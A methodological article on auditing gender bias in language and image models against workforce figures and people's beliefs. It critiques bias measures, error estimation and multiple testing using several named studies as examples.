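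The two divergences rank the models in the example differently. Averaged over the five jobs, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0.27 for Model A and 0.35 for Model C, which puts Model C further from the workforce. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.088 for Model A and 0.071 for Model C, which puts Model A further away. The rankings differ because the Jensen–Shannon divergence penalises the disappearance of a group more heavily. On that measure, taking women from 30% to zero scores 0.169, while taking them from 10% to 50% scores only 0.147, even though the second gap is ten points wider. Which ranking is better depends on whether an auditor thinks erasing a large minority is worse than inflating a small one. Neither divergence shows whether a model's outputs include too many women or too few.

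Entropy measures the variety in the outputs themselves:

$$H=-\sum_g P(g)\log_2 P(g)$$

Entropy is 0 when everyone in a job has the same gender and 1 when the split is even, so it directly detects modal output. The workforce in the example averages 0.74, compared with 0.20 for Model A, 0.68 for Model B and 1.00 for Model C. But entropy doesn't take the base rate into account, so a model that makes 90% of carpenters women has the same entropy as one that makes 90% of them men.

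### Why one number is not enough

The table adds a fourth model, which matches the workforce exactly.

| Measure | Model A (exaggerates) | Model B (shifts) | Model C (equal shares) | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean gap, points | 0 | +10 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean absolute gap, points | 16 | 10 | 24 | 0 |
| Slope | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Gap at the 50% job, points | 0 | +10 | 0 | 0 |
| Rank correlation | 0.95 | 1 | none | 1 |
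| Kullback–Leibler, outputs first | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.088 | 0.018 | 0.071 | 0 |
| Entropy | 0.20 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.74 |

A mean gap of zero can result from exaggeration, equal shares or a perfect match, and a slope of 1 from a perfect match or a shift of any size. The mean absolute gap and the two divergences are above zero for all three faulty models, but they don't show which kind of fault a model has. For example, a model that exaggerates less could score the same as Model B.

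Together, the slope and the gap at the 50% job distinguish all four models, so an audit should report at least those two. They can still fail on real outputs, which don't lie exactly on a line. If a model makes most engineers women and most librarians men, errors in other jobs can bring the slope back to 1. A chart with a dot for every job is the best way to catch such errors.

### Scores that only sort jobs

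Some studies sort jobs into categories and count matches, which discards the size of the gaps. In *Measuring Normative and Descriptive Biases in Language Models Using Census Data*, Touileb, Øvrelid and Velldal (2023) made an early attempt to judge models against both an even split and workforce figures. They tested ten BERT-generation models on official job lists from France, Norway, Britain and the United States. They hid the gendered word in sentences about someone's occupation and recorded the probability that a model gave to each of 28 candidates, including "she" and "the uncles".

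The paper counts a job as female or male if that gender's share is above 55%, and as balanced if both shares are between 45% and 55%. The normative score is the percentage of jobs that are balanced in the model's outputs. The descriptive score is the percentage that fall in the same category in the outputs as in the official figures. The paper calls both "bias scores", although a higher score means a closer match to gender balance or to the official figures.

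RoBERTa-large, an English model, scored 0.00% on the normative measure for British jobs and 34.56% on the descriptive one. All of the 34.56% came from female-majority jobs. The model had evidently labelled every job female, so its score was just the proportion of British jobs on the list that are mostly female. On the American list, the same pattern produced a score of 42.81%. The highest descriptive score in the study was 48.88%, for BERT-large on American jobs, only six points more than a model would score by always answering "female". The two French models showed the opposite pattern and identified no female-majority jobs.

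Touileb and colleagues conclude that most of the models reflect the real distribution to some extent. That conclusion is generous, because giving the same answer every time scores nearly as well. Any score based on matching categories should be reported alongside the score for a constant answer.

A second weakness of the descriptive score is that it doesn't penalize exaggeration. In the five-job example, Model A scores 100%, Model B 80% and Model C 20%. Model A gets a perfect score despite exaggerating, because a job with 30% women and a story collection with none both count as male.

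Girrbach and colleagues count jobs differently. They used five open image generators to make pictures of people in 575 occupations, and compared the gender shares for 365 of them with US workforce figures. They call a job "amplified" if its majority gender has a larger share in the pictures than in the workforce, and "reduced" if the share is smaller. The table gives two of their results as percentages of the jobs in each group.

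| Generator | Male-majority jobs amplified | Female-majority jobs amplified | All jobs amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flux | 86% | 61% | 74% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 82% | 41% | 62% |

Stable Diffusion 3 Medium showed fewer women than there are in most female-majority jobs. The simplest explanation is a shift towards men, which would by itself amplify male-majority jobs and make the last column look like evidence of exaggerated stereotypes. Flux amplified both groups of jobs more often than not, which a shift alone can't explain, so it appears to exaggerate stereotypes as well. The two groups should always have separate columns. Even then, the counts treat a change of one point the same as a change of forty.

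### Shifts measured as odds

Adding a fixed number of percentage points to a share, or subtracting one, can push it above 100% or below 0%. If Model B added 20 points instead of 10, its share of women in Job 5 would be 110%. Statisticians avoid this by using odds, which here are the number of women for each man. The odds are 1 in a job with 50% women and 9 in a job with 90%. Multiplying the odds by a constant, called an odds ratio, can raise the share of women in every job without pushing any share past 100%.

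*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* uses odds ratios to follow one open model, OLMo 3, through its training. Fine-tuning on example conversations multiplied the odds of a female character by 2.31 compared with the base model. This odds ratio then rose to 2.77 after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and to 3.14 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. An odds ratio of 3.14 would raise the share of female characters in a job from 50% to 76%, but from 5% to only 14%.

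The paper concludes that this later training makes characters female more often across occupations while the base model's stereotypes persist. The odds ratios alone can't show that the stereotypes persist, because the regression assigns each training stage a single ratio for all 15 jobs and so assumes that training changed the odds of a female character by the same factor in every job. A separate job-by-job comparison gives better evidence. It shows that the share of female characters moves further above women's share of the workforce at each stage in all but the most male-dominated jobs, and that carpenters and mechanics remain the least likely to be women.

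### *Generating the Modal Worker*

The 2026 persona study by van der Linden and colleagues shows what can go wrong when one of these measures is used in place of the others. The researchers compared personas generated by GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral Medium with 2023 labour figures for the 41 occupations. They report more than 1.5 million personas in total, but the sample sizes they give for each model add up to 1.27 million.

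The clearest result is the modal output described earlier. Its entropy in the typical occupation is 0 for DeepSeek and Mistral, 0.08 for GPT-4 and 0.50 for Gemini. The study's median occupation is about 36% women, and a workforce with that mix has an entropy of 0.94.

The gender that dominated a model's output was usually the real majority in that occupation, but in 27 of the 164 pairs of model and occupation it was the minority. When output is nearly all one gender, such a reversal produces a large gap. In a job with 25% women, a model that shows only men has a gap of −25 points, while one that shows only women has a gap of +75. A few reversals in male-majority jobs can therefore outweigh many jobs in which models show almost no women. That probably happened here, since women were modestly overrepresented on average, with some of the largest excesses among engineers and software developers.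 Men were most overrepresented among truck drivers, construction workers and electricians.

The mean gap is therefore positive. However, an earlier version of the paper, *Race and Gender in LLM-Generated Personas* (2025), reports a pooled shift of −6.1 points (too few women) across all four models. Measured separately, three of the four models have shifts between +6.9 and +10.7 points, and the plain average of all four is +4.8. DeepSeek's smaller sample cannot explain the difference between the pooled shift and this average, because weighting the models by their number of personas still gives about +3.5.

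Part of the answer lies in where the shift is measured. Van der Linden and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve, which can't go below 0% or above 100%:

$$\ln\frac{m}{1-m}=\alpha+\beta\,(w-0.36)$$

Here *m* is the share of women in the model's outputs and *w* is their share of the workforce, both as fractions. The published shift is the curve's gap at the median occupation, where *w* is 0.36. The same coefficients give the gap for an occupation that is 50% women, and the workforce share at which half of a model's personas are women.

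| Model | Published gap at the 36% job | Gap at a 50% job | Personas are half women when the workforce is |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +10.7 | +38 | 36.9% women |
| DeepSeek | +9.1 | +47 | 36.8% women |
| Mistral | +6.9 | +42 | 37.5% women |
| Gemini | −7.6 | +1 | 49.6% women |
| All four pooled | −6.1 | +23 | 42.4% women |

In the five-job example, Model A had a gap of −7 points at a job that is 36% women, without any shift. Gemini also has almost no shift, since its personas become half women almost exactly where the workforce does. Its gap of −7.6 points is therefore what exaggeration produces in a mostly male job. The pooled curve has a gap of −6.1 points at 36% women, +2 at 40% and +23 at 50%. Calling the gap at 36% an underrepresentation of women is a mistake, because it describes only one point on a steep curve.

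That explains how the pooled figure can be negative, but not why it is so far below the average of the four models. The likely cause is that Van der Linden and colleagues use a robust regression, which gives less weight to occupations with an unusually strong influence on the curve. Their appendix also lists ordinary fits for each model, which put all four above the workforce at the 36% job: GPT-4 by 10.6 points, Mistral by 10.3, DeepSeek by 9.8 and Gemini by 1.4. Reweighting alone moved Gemini down by nine points. It may also have lowered the pooled curve, perhaps by discounting male-majority jobs that the models had filled with women. An ordinary pooled fit, with a list of the jobs that lost weight, would show whether this explanation is right.

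Until then, −6.1 is a poor summary of the study. Across the 41 jobs, the models show somewhat too many women on average and exaggerate the gender split of most jobs. It remains unclear how precisely one can estimate such a curve from 41 jobs.

The published slopes exceed 1 by only 0.05 to 0.19, and the paper concludes that the individual models show minimal stereotyping, which is hard to reconcile with outputs that are nearly all one gender. The numbers appear to be average slopes across almost the full range of occupations, about 84 points from the most male to the most female. Output can't rise by more than 100 points over that range, so a model that portrayed only men in male-majority jobs and only women in female-majority jobs would have an average slope of only about 1.19, the same as DeepSeek's. At the steepest part of each curve, the slope is β/4, which is 1.7 for Gemini, 3.7 for GPT-4,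 4.9 for Mistral and 6.9 for DeepSeek. By this measure, all four models exaggerate, and DeepSeek does so about four times as steeply as Gemini.

The salaries in the personas differ from the labour figures in the opposite way. Men earn a median of about $7,000 a year more than women in the same occupation in the official data, but the median difference in the personas was zero for all four models. The comparison covers only occupations for which a model produced both women and men, so it excludes many of the jobs where the model's output was most lopsided.

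## Working out how certain the result is

A measured gap can be wrong for several reasons, and collecting more outputs fixes only one of them.

| Source of error | Do more outputs from the same prompts help? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|
| Too few outputs | Yes | Reading the model's probabilities directly |
| Too few prompts | No | More wordings |
| Too few occupations | No | More jobs, chosen by a stated rule |
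| Mistakes in recording gender | No | Hand-labelled outputs and a correction |
| Poor match between job title and official category | No | Clearer titles, alternative matches |
| Sampling error in the labour survey | No | Larger occupations, several years combined |

### Four versions of Stable Diffusion

Gupta and Brown's *Newer Is Not Fairer* (September 2026) is a good case for studying these errors because it reports its design in detail. The researchers prompted four versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion with the same 20 occupations, each in five wordings, such as "a headshot of a nurse", and made 20 images per wording. This gave 100 images for each occupation and version, or 8,000 in all. Face-analysis software labelled each person as a man or a woman.

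The table gives the average gap from the US workforce in percentage points. Gupta and Brown report the first two columns of gaps, and the third can be calculated from them because each group contains ten jobs.

| Version | All 20 jobs | Ten "female" jobs | Ten "male" jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | −27.1 | −41.1 | −13.1 |
| SD 2.1 | −27.6 | −39.8 | −15.4 |
| SDXL | −31.2 | −45.9 | −16.5 |
| SD 3 Medium | −20.4 | −26.0 | −14.8 |

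All four versions show far too few women. The first two are almost the same, SDXL is worse, and SD 3 Medium is the closest to the workforce. Its improvement over SD 1.5 comes entirely from the female jobs. Measured by average distance from an even split, however, SD 3 Medium (29.1 points) is no better than SD 1.5 (28.9).

### The ±9.8-point interval

Gupta and Brown give each job's output share a 95% confidence interval of about ±9.8 points. If *p* is the chance that an image shows a man and *n* is the number of images, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is

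$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{100}}=0.05$$

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 9.8 points, each way. It is narrower for jobs whose images mostly show one gender, at ±5.9 points when 90% of the images show men. The largest gaps far exceed these margins. For example, SDXL's images of social workers showed 62 points too few women.

The formula fails when every output is the same. All 100 of SD 3 Medium's construction workers were men, which gives an interval of ±0. But a generator that made 3% of its construction workers women would still produce 100 men about 5% of the time. Women are 4% of real construction workers, according to the audit, so these images are only modest evidence that the generator shows too few women.

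The published interval for the whole study is also wrong, though the error doesn't change any conclusion. Men make up 76.4% of the 8,000 images, and the formula gives a range of 75.5% to 77.3%. The published range is 75.1% to 78.7%, which isn't centred on 76.4% and is about as wide as the interval for a single version's 2,000 images.

A bigger problem is that the formula assumes the images are independent, meaning that once *p* is known, the gender in one image gives no clue to the gender in another. But the images here come in groups of 20 that share a prompt, and they also share random seeds, the numbers that set the noise a generator starts from.

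### Does wording matter?

Gupta and Brown measured sensitivity to wording by taking the standard deviation of the share of men across the five prompts. It averages 9.6 points for SD 1.5, 12.0 for both SD 2.1 and SDXL, and 13.3 for SD 3 Medium. They conclude that newer versions are more sensitive to wording.

However, each share rests on only 20 images. If all five prompts had exactly the same 50% chance of producing a man, their shares would still vary with a standard deviation of about

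$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{20}}\approx 0.112$$

or 11 points. In an evenly split job, then, a spread of 12 points is hardly evidence that wording matters.

Most of the jobs aren't evenly split, and chance produces less spread in lopsided ones. A job that is *d* points from an even split has a chance spread of $\sqrt{(50^2-d^2)/20}$ points. The average distance is about 29 points in both SD 1.5 and SD 3 Medium, so the chance spread can average at most about 9. SD 1.5's spread of 9.6 is barely above that, so it could easily be chance. SD 3 Medium's 13.3 is well above it, which suggests that wording has a real effect. Squared spreads add, so removing 9 points of chance from 13.3 leaves an effect of roughly 10 points.

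The shared seeds complicate this calculation. The audit used the same 20 seeds for every version and occupation, and presumably for every prompt. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) found that certain seeds tend to produce greyscale images or borders whatever the prompt. A classifier could identify with more than 99.9% accuracy which of 1,024 seeds had produced an image, but the study didn't examine gender. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) describes a search for starting noise that makes the prompt "photo of a doctor" produce a person of a chosen gender and race. Noise can therefore affect gender, but nobody has shown that the same seed tends to produce men across different prompts.

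In the extreme case, if the seed alone determined gender, all five prompts would give identical results. Any spread between them would have to come from wording, so 11 points would be too high an allowance for chance. But the 100 images would contain only 20 independent results, so the interval for the job would be ±22 points instead of ±9.8. The same 20 seeds would also affect every job, so averaging over jobs wouldn't cancel their influence.

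A better test would compare answers to different wordings with answers to repeats of the same wording. *BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) did this with eight language models that had to agree or disagree with stereotyped statements. Answers changed in 10.5% of cases across three wordings, but also in 6.3% across three identical requests. More than half of the apparent sensitivity to wording was therefore variation that occurs even when the wording stays the same.

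For images, a researcher could make five batches with different wordings and five with the same wording, using new seeds in every batch. With 100 images per batch and an even gender split, the standard deviation due to chance falls to 5 percentage points. If, across a range of jobs, the results vary no more between different wordings than between repeats of the same wording, there is no evidence that wording matters.

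The researcher could also use the existing images. For each job, they would shuffle the five prompt labels among the images that share a seed, recalculate the spread, and repeat this thousands of times. An actual spread larger than nearly all the shuffled ones would be good evidence that wording matters.

### Ten thousand personas from one prompt

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the error due to the choice of test questions from the error due to randomness in the answers. The same reasoning applies to prompts. With *J* prompts and *K* outputs from each, the standard error is approximately

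$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{J}+\frac{p(1-p)}{JK}}$$

Here τ is the standard deviation of the model's true output share across wordings. Raising *K* reduces only the second term.

Suppose τ, the standard deviation across prompt wordings, is 10 points and the outputs are evenly split by gender overall. With 10,000 personas from one prompt, the simple formula gives an interval of ±1 point, but the interval for the model's average across wordings is about ±20 points. Twenty prompts with ten personas each reduce that to about ±8 points, using a fiftieth as many personas.

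Van der Linden and colleagues collected up to 10,000 personas per job and model, all from one fixed prompt. The models mostly returned their most likely output, so nearly every persona had the same gender as the one before. The personas show very precisely how a model responds to "Generate a profile for: truck driver in the United States", but they are little evidence of how it would respond to "Describe a random truck driver". The researchers acknowledge this limit and suggest comparing "a typical" engineer with "a random" one. Providers have since retired some of the model versions, so those can no longer be tested this way.

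Small changes of wording can greatly change a bias score. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) reports that a minimal edit cut one model's score from 0.80 to 0.19 without changing the available answers. Gan and colleagues also compared ways of allocating 200 responses across templates. The bias score differed from the score for the full set of 360 templates by an average of 10.63 points when all the responses used a single template, and by 1.86 when they were spread at random over the full set. Their templates vary the task and the model's assigned role as well as the wording, and most of their statements aren't about gender, so the benefit of spreading responses may be smaller in a study of job titles.

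Intervals can include the variation between prompts. *Gender Bias in Instruction-Guided Speech Synthesis Models* (2025) calculates each job's interval from ten prompts. One speech model gave medical assistants a female voice 41.2% of the time, ±10.2 points, and another did so 99.4% of the time, ±0.6 points.

A clustered standard error is an error estimate that allows for such groups. In three tests of language models, Miller found that clustered errors were between 1.1 and 3 times as large as simple ones. In the Stable Diffusion trend, SDXL showed 4.0 points more men than SD 1.5, with a simple interval of ±2.5 points. If the errors were twice as large, the interval would be ±5.0 points and the difference would be compatible with chance. SD 3 Medium's improvement of 10.9 points over SDXL would remain statistically significant even if the errors were three times as large.

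However, all four versions received the same jobs and prompts. In such cases, Miller recommends comparing models on matched items, which removes the variation they share and usually narrows the interval. A job-by-job comparison would therefore be a fairer test of whether SDXL is worse. The software library *evalci* (2026) handles both clustered errors and matched comparisons.

### How many jobs, and which ones

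A study of 20 jobs can be precise about those jobs and still be a poor guide to occupations in general. Gupta and Brown's interval of ±1.8 points for each version covers only random variation in the images. If their 20 jobs were a random sample of all occupations, the difference between male and female jobs would by itself widen the interval for SD 1.5's average gap to at least ±6 points.

Gupta and Brown chose the jobs to cover a range of sectors and to include strongly male and strongly female work, so they aren't a random sample. With ten male and ten female jobs, SD 3 Medium's average gap is 6.7 points smaller than SD 1.5's. With 15 male jobs and five female ones, and the same average for each group, it would be only 2.5 points smaller. With male jobs alone, SD 3 Medium would look slightly worse than SD 1.5.

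Other lists are skewed in different ways. Contreras used 75 jobs divided evenly into male, female and neutral, so an average over them reflects that division. Van der Linden and colleagues followed earlier audits and required at least 50,000 workers per job, which leaves out rare occupations. The workforce comparison in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* uses 15 selected jobs. To draw conclusions about occupations in general, a researcher can take a random sample from the official table, or use every job in it that has a published share and makes sense as a prompt.

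Choosing jobs after seeing the results creates another problem. Gupta and Brown tested a fifth generator, GPT-image-1, on the five jobs they describe as most stereotyped in images from the other four. It showed fewer men than the other four did, 68.5% against 84.5%. But jobs selected for extreme results in four generators will tend to look less extreme in a fifth, even if it is equally stereotyped in other jobs. Gupta and Brown rightly call the comparison exploratory, since it uses one prompt and only 20 images per job. *Strike a POSE* (2026) has a better design for its own 20 jobs, using one set of seeds to find the direction of each stereotype and a separate set to report how well its method reduces bias.

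### Error in the workforce share

The workforce share is an estimate too. In technical notes from 2006, the Bureau of Labor Statistics gives an approximate standard error for a percentage *w* in an occupation with *y* workers:

$$SE=f\sqrt{\frac{b}{y}\,w(100-w)}$$

For employed women, *b* is 2,782 and the factor *f* for a yearly average is 0.66. A job with 100,000 workers, half of them women, therefore has a 95% interval of about ±11 points, as wide as the one for 100 images. For the 3.5 million registered nurses, the interval is ±1.2 points.

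For the small category of judges and magistrates, the interval is about ±14 points. If the category was about the same size in both years, the interval for the difference between the audit's figure and the 2025 figure is roughly ±20 points, so chance alone could explain the 16-point jump.

Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. If a generator's 100 images of judges are split evenly between men and women, the margin of error on that split is ±9.8 percentage points. The survey figure for judges has a margin of ±14 points, so the gap between the two has a margin of about ±17. Generating 10,000 images would reduce this only to about ±14, because the survey's error would stay the same.

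These figures are rough and probably too narrow for today's survey, because in 2006 only about 7.5% of eligible households went uninterviewed in a typical month. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Calculating Approximate Standard Errors and Confidence Intervals for Current Population Survey Estimates* (2018) gives a newer formula and refers users to updated parameters. The bureau generally uses 90% intervals, according to its *Understanding Standard Errors (SEs) and Confidence Intervals*. Multiplying their half-width by 1.19 makes them comparable with 95% intervals. Neither kind accounts for systematic errors, such as those from households that don't respond.

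### Testing many jobs at once

Twenty jobs with four versions each give 80 results. If a researcher tested each at the usual 5% level and no real gaps existed, about four would look significant by chance. If the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false alarm would be 98%.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 80 tests of 100 images each, an evenly split output would have to differ from a known workforce share by about 17 points to count as significant, instead of 9.8. This suits a study in which wrongly reporting even one gap would be a serious problem, but it misses many real gaps.

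The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected proportion of false alarms among the results called significant. The researcher ranks the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

$$p_{(k)}\le \frac{k}{m}\times 0.05$$

That result and all those ranked before it count as significant. Suppose five jobs have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.045 and 0.20. Their limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three pass. Four would pass without a correction, and only one with the Bonferroni correction.

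Gupta and Brown applied this procedure to the ten tests they report, but not to the 80 results for individual jobs. Omitting it hardly matters for gaps of 60 points, but it does matter for results near the edge of an interval. No correction of this kind can fix p-values that are too small because the researcher treated related images as independent.

### The minimum to report

A reader needs the following to judge how certain a result is:

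- the exact prompts, model version, date and settings, including whether prompts or jobs shared seeds;
- the number of jobs, prompts and outputs per prompt, and how and when the researcher chose the jobs;
- for each job, the output share, the workforce share and the gap, with an interval and a statement of which errors it covers;
- the official category and year behind each workforce share, with its margin of error or at least the number of workers;
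- the method of recording gender, its separate error rates for women and men, and the number of outputs checked by hand;
- the number of comparisons made, including those that found nothing, and the correction used.

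## Comparing outputs with people's beliefs and with training text

Even a large, precisely measured gap between a model's outputs and the workforce share doesn't show where the model's gender associations come from. Suppose a model writes stories about 100 carpenters and makes 99 of them men. It may have learned who works as a carpenter or what people think carpenters are like. About 97% of US carpenters are men, and most people think of carpentry as men's work, so both explanations predict nearly the same stories.

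Researchers can also compare a model's outputs with the perceived share, which is the gender make-up that people believe an occupation has, as measured by surveys or ratings. This can help to show whether the outputs follow people's beliefs or the actual make-up of the workforce. The comparison is most informative for jobs that people are wrong about. If people think that 30% of the workers in a job are women when the real figure is 60%, a model that portrays 30% of them as women is following the belief.

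### How accurate beliefs are

*True gender ratios and stereotype rating norms* (Garnham, Doehren and Gygax, 2015) compares estimates from an earlier survey with British figures, mostly official, for 290 roles. In the survey, 281 English speakers estimated the real split between women and men in 422 roles, in steps of 10%. The mean estimate was 43% women, close to the real mean of 44%. Across the roles, estimates and real shares correlated at 0.755.

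Much of the remaining disagreement came from the official figures. The correlation rose to 0.849 for the 205 roles that matched an official category well, but was only 0.273 for the rest. "Manager", for example, belonged to 121 official categories. For seven roles, including butler, curator and tailor, people's estimate of the share of men was more than 50 points above the official figure. Garnham and colleagues considered six of those seven official figures questionable. The seventh, the British figure for barbers, may include hairdressers. The US table lists barbers separately, at 17.7% women.

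People's estimates were also less extreme than the facts. The average estimate was never below 15% women or above 84%, while the real shares ran from 0% to 100%. People may avoid the ends of the scale because they know that a few women do the job, or because they want to seem open-minded. The standard deviation was about 30 points for the real shares and 17 for the estimates. (The paper prints these two numbers the other way round, but 53 roles have a real share of exactly 0% or 100%, which makes a spread as small as 17 impossible.)

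This compression affects any comparison with a model. The slope of a regression line is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two standard deviations, so a model that matched every real share exactly would have a slope against people's estimates of

$$0.755\times\frac{30}{17}\approx 1.33$$

A slope above 1 normally indicates exaggeration. Here it would mean only that people's estimates are cautious.

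### Turning ratings into percentages

Several studies of language models take their perceived shares from a list that psychologists made for a reading experiment. In *Comprehending Pronouns*, Kennison and Trofe (2003) had people rate 405 nouns from 1 (stereotypically female) to 7 (stereotypically male) to find 32 strongly male and 32 strongly female words. In the experiment, people read more slowly when a sentence about an executive continued with "she", or one about a secretary with "he".

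To compare these ratings with a model's outputs, Chen and colleagues convert them into percentages in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*:

$$\text{perceived share of men}=\frac{\text{rating}-1}{6}\times 100\%$$

The average rating of 1.83 for "secretary" converts to 14% men. The rating of 5 for "executive" converts to 67% men, which happens to equal the current share of men among US chief executives.

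That agreement is luck, because a rating isn't an estimate of a percentage. Someone who knows that 3% of carpenters are women can still rate "carpenter" 7 because few words for jobs seem more male, and the formula converts that rating to 0% women. Someone who knows nothing about a job may choose 4, which the formula converts to 50%. The formula also treats every step on the scale as 16.7 percentage points, though nobody asked the raters to space their answers evenly.

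Another reasonable formula can give very different percentages. Farkas and Németh (2020), in *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, surveyed 1,000 Hungarians about 100 jobs, using a scale from 1 (very masculine) to 6 (very feminine). They gave "very" answers a weight of 2.5, plain answers 1.5 and "somewhat" answers 0.5. A job's femininity score is the total weight of its feminine answers divided by the total weight of all answers. If everyone called a job "somewhat feminine", this formula would score it as 100% feminine. Spacing the six answers evenly from 0% to 100%, as Chen and colleagues do with seven, would score it as 60%.

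Comparing ranks is safer because any formula that rises with the average rating leaves the jobs in the same order, so a researcher doesn't have to know what a rating of 5 means. Farkas and Németh's formula is an exception, because it depends on how the answers are spread as well as on their average. Ranks also don't show how large a gap is.

### Old ratings

The ratings are more than twenty years old, but their order seems to have lasted. Grant, Kotek and colleagues (2017) had 86 people rate the nouns again for *Stereotypical Gender Effects in 2016* and found a correlation of 0.96 with the 2003 ratings. Men and younger people used the ends of the scale less than the original raters had. If that trend has continued, percentages converted from the 2003 ratings are now too extreme, but the ranks should still be roughly right. Individual jobs may have changed rank, though, and the old list lacks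 newer ones such as "blogger", which Grant and colleagues had to add.

Beliefs also depend on whom researchers ask. In *Data From the NeFeLaE Project* (2026), which covers French and Brazilian adults, "cook" scored 35 in one country and 64 in the other, on a scale where scores below 50 mean a job seems masculine. So a Brazilian or French audit can't simply use American ratings. *Stereotypically thinking* (2024), a set of English and Polish ratings, measures masculinity and femininity on separate scales. This distinguishes a job that seems both masculine and feminine from one that seems neither, but it makes converting the ratings into percentages even harder to justify.

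The best source for people's beliefs is a new survey of the product's intended users, with the same job titles as the prompts. Asking "Out of 100 people who do this job in your country, how many are women?" gives a percentage directly, so no conversion is needed. Kazemi and colleagues, a World Bank team, came close with a four-country survey that asked who most often does each role rather than who should.

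### Whether models follow beliefs or the workforce

Chen and colleagues compared their models' stories with both the 2003 ratings and the 2023 US labour figures, using the 106 jobs they could match across the two lists. Women made up at least 80% of the main characters in 35 jobs, and men did so in five. Averaged over the ten models, the share of women among main characters was 20.9 percentage points above the workforce figure and 26.3 points above the converted ratings.

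Those averages don't show that the models are closer to the workforce. The second gap is 5.4 points larger than the first for all ten models because the averages of the two lists differ by that amount, and the difference would be the same whatever a model wrote.

The order of the jobs is more informative. Chen and colleagues measured it with Kendall's tau, which takes every possible pair of jobs and checks whether two lists agree about which of the pair has the larger share of men. If *C* is the number of pairs on which they agree and *D* the number on which they disagree, then, ignoring ties,

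$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

Tau is 1 when the two lists have the same order, 0 when they order half the pairs the same way, and −1 when one list reverses the other. The table shows the models with the highest values, the smallest difference and the largest difference.

| Model | Tau with workforce | Tau with ratings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.03 |
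| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| Average of all ten | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.08 |

All ten models ranked the jobs from most male to most female in an order closer to people's ratings than to the actual workforce. The average model put 78% of job pairs in the same order as the workforce and 82% in the same order as the ratings. This is compatible with the surplus of women in the outputs, since a model can raise the share of women in every job and still leave carpenters the most male and secretaries the most female.

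A difference of four pairs in a hundred sounds trivial, but the two lists resemble each other so closely that it could matter. A partial correlation shows how strongly outputs follow beliefs once the workforce is held constant. With *m* for the model, *b* for beliefs and *w* for the workforce, it is

$$r_{mb\cdot w}=\frac{r_{mb}-r_{mw}\,r_{bw}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{mw}^2)(1-r_{bw}^2)}}$$

Suppose beliefs and the workforce correlate at 0.85, about the value for Garnham and colleagues' well-matched roles, and a model correlates at 0.90 with beliefs and 0.80 with the workforce. The model's partial correlation with beliefs, controlling for the workforce, is then 0.70. Swapping *b* and *w* in the formula gives only 0.15 for the workforce. Beliefs would statistically account for nearly all of the model's correlation with the workforce.

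Chen and colleagues' result could also come from how jobs are matched to the labour figures. The ratings are for the exact word in the prompt, whereas the labour figures are often for a broader category. For example, "writer" and "author" have separate ratings but share one category in the labour figures. A model that exactly reproduced the real share for every job would still appear to follow beliefs if people's beliefs correlated at 0.85 with those shares, while the official figures, with their broader categories, correlated at only 0.80. Poor matches reduced the correlation far more than this among the British roles.

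Timing could have the same effect. The ratings date from 2003 and the labour figures from 2023, but much of the text that models learn from was written before 2023. A model that had learned the makeup of the 2003 workforce might match the 2003 ratings better than the 2023 labour figures, without having learned anything about people's beliefs.

The ten models are also not independent confirmations, because they all wrote about the same 106 jobs. The very small p-values in the paper show that each tau differs from zero, but not that the two taus differ from each other. To test that, a researcher could draw 106 jobs at random from the list, allowing repeats, recalculate the difference between the taus, and repeat this several thousand times. If the tau for the ratings is higher in nearly every draw, the choice of jobs is unlikely to explain the result. Repeating the test with only the well-matched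 jobs, and with a labour table from 2003, would address the other two explanations.

### Earlier results

Before chatbots were common, Farkas and Németh compared Google Translate's choice of pronouns with the Hungarian census, US labour figures and their own survey. Hungarian has one pronoun for "he" and "she", so the system had to choose when it translated a sentence such as "ő egy orvos" ("he or she is a doctor") into English. They found its translations closer to people's perceptions than to the statistics. In the comparison with statistics, the ideal translator writes "she" for any job in which most workers are women. Like Touileb and colleagues' descriptive score, that standard doesn't penalise exaggeration.

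The pronoun test in *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2023) gave a similar but weaker result. For "he", the four models' choices had a tau of 0.67 with the 2003 ratings and 0.50 with the labour figures. For "she", the values were 0.49 and 0.46, a very small difference for a test with 30 jobs. The design may also have favoured the ratings, because the researchers used ratings to pick one job that seems male and one that seems female for each sentence.

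*Assessing Gender Bias in LLMs* (2024) reached the opposite conclusion. It had five OpenAI models answer "male" or "female" for more than 600 jobs, and all five models' answers were closer to the labour figures than to the ratings. However, the study compared the models with ratings on one list of 404 jobs and with labour figures on another list of 316, so the closer match could come from the difference in jobs.

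The result could also come from the study's measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which depends on the percentages and not just their order. Suppose a model gives "male" a probability of 99% for carpenters. Its divergence from the real workforce, which is 96.9% men, is 0.014 bits. If people's converted rating were 85% men, the divergence from that rating would be 0.18 bits, about twelve times as large, even if the model ranked all the jobs in the same order as people do. Models that have to answer in one word tend to give extreme probabilities, and average ratings tend to avoid extremes, so this measure will often place such models closer to the workforce than to people's ratings.

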